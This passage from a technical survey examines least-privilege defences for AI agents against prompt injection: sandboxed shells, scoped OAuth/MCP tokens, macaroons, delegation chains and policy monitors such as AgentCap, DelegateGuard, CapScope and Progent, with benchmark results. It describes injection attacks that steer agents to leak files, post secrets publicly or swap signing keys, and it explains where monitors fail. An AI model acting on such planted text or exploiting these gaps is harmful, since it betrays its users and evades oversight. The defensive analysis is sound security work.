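| Hu and colleagues, no defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, nothing passes | 0% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, short hints | 62.5% | 0% |

The short hints preserved the agent's usefulness at about twice the cost per bug, but they don't guarantee protection. When Hu and colleagues attacked with text tailored to the design, 11 of 232 attempts succeeded. In both designs, the agent with the shell also reads the project's code. This assumes that strangers can write bug reports but not code comments, an assumption that is often false for downloaded software.

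Another reply is to judge what a command does instead of what it says. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, describe a shell that works like this:

1. It runs each command in a sandbox, where any changes to files go into a temporary layer and the real files stay as they were.
2. It records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts, and adds their labels to the command's own.
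3. Before it forwards a network request, it checks whether that server may receive data with those labels. If not, it blocks the request, and the agent can ask the user to allow it on another try.
4. When the command finishes, it checks the changed files. If the policy allows all the changes, it applies them. Otherwise, the user accepts or discards them together.

This restores much of what made OpenSSH's monitor effective. The shell can check a list of changed files or a server's address without analyzing the command, and it stores the labels where the command cannot alter them.

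Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model, on 17 office tasks and on the 89 command-line tasks of a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. They compared it with a sandbox that allowed everything but asked about each action it could not show to be safe:

| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
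| Terminal-Bench tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |

A simulated approver that never made a mistake answered the requests, so the test does not show whether real users would decide better with fewer questions. In a separate test with no approver, all 51 attacks succeeded in the permissive sandbox, and none of 40 succeeded in Flowsh. The testers let the attacker dictate the model's output as soon as hostile text reached it, so these attacks did not depend on fooling the model.

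Without an approver, though, Flowsh completed only 12 of 33 runs of office tasks that involved untrusted data, compared with all 18 runs that involved none. It also stops every process when a command ends, so 21 Terminal-Bench runs that needed a server or similar program to keep running failed. Each command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox.

In Kim and colleagues' sample settings, files count as untrusted and private unless labeled otherwise. If Ana started her agent in the directory containing the 12 files, Flowsh would let it compress them without asking. It would need her approval before letting the agent mail the list, because the list comes from private, untrusted data. But Flowsh, like Claude Code's proxy, identifies a destination only by its server, so Ana would have to read the command to see who the message is for and what it contains.

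## Granting tools, mail and network access one task at a time

Restricting which files and servers a program can reach does not limit what it can do with a mail password or a cloud token, because each one authorizes thousands of possible actions. To match this authority to the task, Ana needs a credential that permits only one message to her colleague.

### Tokens, scopes and audiences

Many online services let programs act for a user through OAuth, a standard in which the user approves the access and an authorisation server issues an *access token*. The program sends this token with each request instead of the user's password. Most access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them.

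A token can carry *scopes*, labels for kinds of action such as "files:read". It can also have an *audience*, the one service that should accept it. Audience restriction stops a hostile calendar service from reading Ana's mail with the token her agent sent it. It does not limit what the agent does at the mail service, where a typical scope for sending mail covers any message to any address.

Agents often reach such services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits. The current rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on OAuth:

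1. The agent's local program calls an MCP server without a token. The server refuses and names the scopes the request needs.
2. The program sends Ana to the authorisation server to approve them, and specifies which MCP server the token is for.
3. The program repeats its request with the token. The MCP server must check that it is the token's intended audience.
4. If a later request needs another scope, the server refuses again and the program asks for a broader token.

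In step 4, the program requests the new scope and every scope it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the protocol, connects this to long tasks that need more privileges as they proceed. But it makes permissions harder to limit to one task. If Ana's agent gained permission to send mail on Monday and needs her calendar on Tuesday, the new token will cover both unless the program starts afresh.

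Authorisation is also optional in MCP, and these rules apply only to servers that communicate over HTTP. A server that runs on Ana's machine and exchanges text directly with the agent should take its credentials from its environment, much as other programs inherit tokens from her shell. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) points out that MCP has no standard way to restrict a call's purpose, the origin of its arguments, or which permissions an agent may hold together, or to require that certain steps come before the call. A server could define a scope for one message to one address, but MCP does not require it to.

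The rules do address one kind of confused deputy. Some MCP servers pass requests on to another company's service, where they use the same client ID for all their users' programs. Suppose Ana has already approved that ID, and an attacker registers a new program with the MCP server and gets her to click a link. If the other service skips its consent page because it recognises the ID, the attacker's program gains access in her name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires such servers to get the user's consent for each newly registered program. It also forbids an MCP server to pass on the token it received and requires it to use a separate one for the other service.

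### A token for one message

In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues introduced the *macaroon*, a bearer token to which any holder can add conditions. These conditions can restrict what the token allows but never expand it, as Tallam (2026) explains in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*.

This works through a keyed hash, a function H that turns a key and some text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. Suppose the mail service has a secret key K and gives Ana a macaroon with the identifier "ana-mail". It computes

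t₀ = H(K, "ana-mail"),

and each added condition cᵢ produces a new code,

tᵢ = H(tᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

The macaroon contains the identifier, the conditions and only the latest code. The holder can add a condition without contacting the mail service by computing the next code and discarding the old one. Removing the latest condition would require the previous code, which the holder cannot recover. When someone presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with the macaroon's code, and checks every condition.

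At 14:00, a program Ana trusts could derive a token for the agent like this:

| Condition added | What the token then allows |
|---|---|
| None | Anything Ana can do with her mail |
| action = send | Any message to any address |
| every recipient = colleague@example.org | Any number of messages to the colleague |
| time < 14:10 | The same, but only until 14:10 |
| ticket 58213, at most one use | One message to the colleague before 14:10 |

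If hostile text leads the agent to add "every recipient = thief@example.net", the token becomes useless, because no message can meet both that condition and the existing one on recipients. Adding "time < 15:00" does not extend the existing deadline. The trusted program must add its conditions before the agent receives the token, since an agent with the original macaroon could leave them out.

The hash alone can't enforce the one-message limit, because copies of a macaroon are identical. The mail service has to record when ticket 58213 is used and refuse the ticket after that.

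The token doesn't restrict the message's text, so the agent could still include private material. If a trusted program writes the list first, it can add a condition that fixes the exact text. A bigger practical problem is that the service must be able to check every condition, and mail services generally don't support conditions this specific. A small gateway program can solve this by holding Ana's ordinary token where the agent can't reach it and accepting only narrower tokens from the agent.

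### Passing authority to sub-agents

An agent may divide its work among sub-agents. Suppose Ana's main agent has one sub-agent compress files and another send the message. If both receive all the main agent's credentials, hostile text in a large file can get the compressing sub-agent to send mail.

Tallam's architecture, published in June 2026, makes each decision against the whole chain of delegation instead of the latest caller. Each link records a party, its set of capabilities K, the time of the delegation and how long it lasts. Each set must lie within the one before, so Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ. The last party's effective authority is the intersection

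K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ,

after the system has removed any capabilities that have expired. Ana's chain might look like this:

| Party | Capabilities | From | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Everything in her account | 09:00 | 8 hours |
| Main agent | Search, compress 12 files, send one message to the colleague | 14:00 | 10 minutes |
| Mail sub-agent | Send one message to the colleague | 14:08 | 10 minutes |

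The intersection matters here because of the expiry times, even though each set lies within the previous one. The sub-agent's ten-minute grant is no longer than the main agent's, but it started later and would run until 14:18. The intersection ends the sub-agent's authority at 14:10, when the main agent's grant expires.

Each delegating party signs its link, so the signature check fails if an agent widens its own entry. Tallam contrasts this with OAuth's on-behalf-of exchange, in which a program swaps one token for another. The new token does not natively carry the chain and may include scopes that an intermediary never held. The intersection would have blocked the payment in the earlier invoice example, because the agent that passed on the request had only read permission.

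This rule stops a deputy from exceeding its caller's authority, but Tallam overstates its effect in saying that it forecloses the confused deputy problem. The stranger who wrote the notes on Ana's disk is not a link in the chain, so the intersection still contains everything Ana gave her agent. The rule also blocks some useful deputies. Hardy's compiler would have needed a second chain, starting with Tymshare, to record its statistics, because its users had no right to write to that file.

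The architecture also records who each action is for. For every decision, it stores the full chain of delegation, the outcome and the policy clauses behind it, sealed so that later changes are detectable. If an unwanted message goes out, an investigator can see that the mail sub-agent sent it for the main agent, which was acting for Ana, whereas a Unix log would show only user 1000. However, the record does not identify whose text prompted the message.

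Such a record cannot undo the act. Ana can decompress a file but not unsend an email, so Tallam requires policies to authorise irreversible acts explicitly. Tallam has implemented and tested the core that makes these decisions, but not the full system with a live agent.

### AgentCap's token for every call

AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, places a gateway between an agent and its MCP servers. The agent requests a token before each call, and a policy engine issues one only if all of these conditions hold:

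- The engine has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments do not come solely from untrusted text.
- The policy permits the purpose that the agent declares.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds tokens for any steps that must come first.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

Here is a rule for Ana's message, modelled on AgentCap's sample policy for a bank:

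    grant send_list {
      action: write
      resource: "mail/outbox"
      intent: [report_compression]
      requires: [find_large]
      ttl: 600s
      budget: 1
      bound_params: [recipient]
    }

The last line does most to prevent theft. Much like CaMeL's labels, it allows an address that appears in Ana's request but not one that appears only in the stranger's notes. The "intent" line adds less, because the model declares its own purpose. The budget allows one call per token, but none of the seven conditions counts the tokens an agent has already used. Limiting the whole task to one message would need another rule.

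Each refusal multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7. With the default settings, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27, and AgentCap then suspends the agent. This stops an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but the stranger could also use it to interrupt Ana's work with text that provokes three refused calls.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on the 949 attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks used to test CaMeL, and on 1,054 from another benchmark, InjecAgent:

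| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 69.9% |

With no attacker present, AgentCap lowered task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o were meant only to change the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or passed a malicious value through a field not labelled as untrusted.

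The zeros for GPT-5.4 are impressive, but each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers did not adapt to AgentCap. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand from descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. They froze the policies before testing, which is fair, but a developer writing policies for a real agent cannot see users' future requests.

### Destinations that outsiders can read

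*DelegateGuard* describes a similar monitor focused on delegation. Each grant specifies its holder, a purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder's authority can be passed down. A sub-agent's grant can only narrow these terms. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, which matters when a sub-agent resumes after the user has cancelled the task.

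The monitor's developers built 45 attacks from five office workflows, three places to plant hostile text and three kinds of violation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. This mainly shows that the program follows its specification, since each attack asked for something outside the grant. A harder test had 26 attacks, including four kinds that stayed within the granted authority. The last column comes from a separate test of sub-agents that acted after cancellation:

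| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 | Acts after cancellation that went through, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| A fixed list of destinations | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Labels on data | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| A filter that looks for the secret | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All three of DelegateGuard's leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's legitimate task was to post a comment that outsiders could read. *DelegateGuard* proves that this weakness affects every monitor of its type.

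Let x stand for everything the monitor checks, namely the actor, purpose, operation, data labels, destination and chain of grants. Let m be the message. A monitor that ignores content and quantity makes its decision f from x alone, so for any two messages m and m′,

f(x, m) = f(x, m′).

If the monitor allows a useful message m to a destination that outsiders can read, it must also allow m′, which has the same x but contains a secret. Outsiders could then read the secret.

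In the code-review case, suppose the agent is reviewing a flaw that the maintainers want to keep secret until they have fixed it. A useful public comment might be "Check the length of this field before copying it." Hostile text in the code causes the agent to post a full description of the flaw instead. The monitor allows either comment, whatever its length, because both have the same actor, purpose, operation, label and destination.

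The proof depends on the labels staying the same. A system that reliably labeled the secret differently could block it if the grant did not cover that label. In this test, however, the agent declared the labels itself and could omit them. The legitimate comment also drew on the same confidential material, so the grant had to cover that material's label anyway.

Ana's message goes to a private mailbox, so the proof does not apply as long as no outsider can read that mailbox. If her colleague's address were a mailing list with a public archive, the one permitted message could publish a confidential file. The developers' results fit this distinction. DelegateGuard's leaks fell to zero when they treated every legitimate destination as private. With three more workflows that had public destinations, 36 of 84 attacks leaked.

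For public destinations, the developers recommend adding both a content filter and *declassification*, in which a trusted party approves particular data for release. They have not yet tested the two together. The filter alone could not distinguish a proper disclosure from a leak, and with it in place agents completed only 20 per cent of legitimate tasks in tests of whole workflows. The developers also recommend blocking direct network connections so that an agent cannot bypass the monitor.

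### Who writes the policy

A monitor can only enforce the grant it receives. When DelegateGuard's developers added one unnecessary outside address to the grants, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor had not changed. With a wrong label on the actions, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate ones.

For the compression task, Ana can supply the size, the age and the address herself. Supplying such details is much harder for an open-ended request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". CaMeL cannot plan this kind of task because the steps depend on the email's contents.

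Developers can write rules in advance for each kind of work, as AgentCap requires. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue in *MiniScope* that writing these rules takes security expertise, and that relying on a language model to confine the agent gives no rigorous guarantee. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope instead orders OAuth scopes by which ones contain others, and uses a cost model to settle the remaining choices.

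A task may have no single least privilege. For example, an agent might be able to do a task either by reading the subject lines of all Ana's mail or by reading the full text of one folder. Neither grant is smaller, because neither contains the other. The choice then depends on how someone has weighed the two kinds of access.

Another approach is to have a model write the policy before it reads any untrusted text. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which does this for coding agents. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. CapScope checks this prediction and fixes it as the limit on permissions for the session. Each sub-agent then gets a smaller set of permissions within that limit.

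In one example, a developer asks an agent to fix failing login tests. An attacker has planted a file that makes the test output include a notice that a signing key has changed, along with the attacker's own key as the replacement. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads this notice, but only another sub-agent may edit source files, so the attempt to replace the key fails. A single policy for the whole task would have allowed the change, because fixing the tests requires editing source files.

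Bouras and colleagues ran 300 trials, 75 for each of four arrangements. The injected action occurred in 3 trials under CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 under each of the other three. CapScope completed 68 repairs, and the others completed 68 to 72 each. They did not test hostile file names, even though the policy-writing model reads file names. An allowed test command can run any code in the project, so CapScope still needs a sandbox.

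Freezing the policy in this way would leave the TODO list unfinished, because the first policy could cover little more than finding the email. Progent lets a model propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, a logic solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent applies a policy change automatically if it only narrows the policy. Any other change needs approval. In Ana's task, the first policy might allow the agent to compress any file it finds. Once the search has returned 12 file names, the model can narrow the policy to those 12 files without asking her. Adding the thief's address would expand the policy, so it would need approval even if the stranger's text made it seem harmless.

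Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. A policy written once from the request reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 2.5 per cent. With policy updates turned on and every expansion approved automatically, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent, partly because many updates removed permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) recommends having a separate, isolated model judge the updates. Progent's model already decides whether to propose an update without seeing the tool's result, but it then reads that result to write the new policy.

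Generated policies can also be too strict. Progent's own tests showed little loss of useful work. But when Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it completed 68.0 per cent of tasks with no attacker present, compared with 78.4 per cent for AgentCap, and stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap did. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate calls because they allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted. The comparison somewhat favours AgentCap, because its policies came from people who had read the task descriptions.

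| System | Who writes the policy | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the system | Useful work | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Developers | 45.6%, 5.1% | 3.1 points fewer tasks with no attacker | None |
| DelegateGuard, conversations of several turns | Developers, through templates | 84%, 20% | All tasks completed | None |
| CapScope | A model, from the request and file names | 44–63%, 4% | 68 of 75 repairs, against 68–72 | Turned off |
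| Progent, its own test on AgentDojo | A model, updated during the task | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change | 6% of updates, approved automatically |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because the models and attacks differ. For example, DelegateGuard's figures come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that followed nearly every hostile instruction in a separate test. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least-privilege systems, and argues that they should measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

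Only Progent's figures indicate how often a user would have to make a decision, but they are a share of policy updates, not a number per task, so they can't be compared directly with Flowsh's 1.2 approvals per office task. Shi and colleagues also report that manual approval reduced successful attacks to zero, but they assumed a security-conscious user who refuses unrestricted payments and rejects malicious addresses. In the TODO example, that user would first have to decide whether an email from Alice justifies letting the agent read the inbox and post to Slack.
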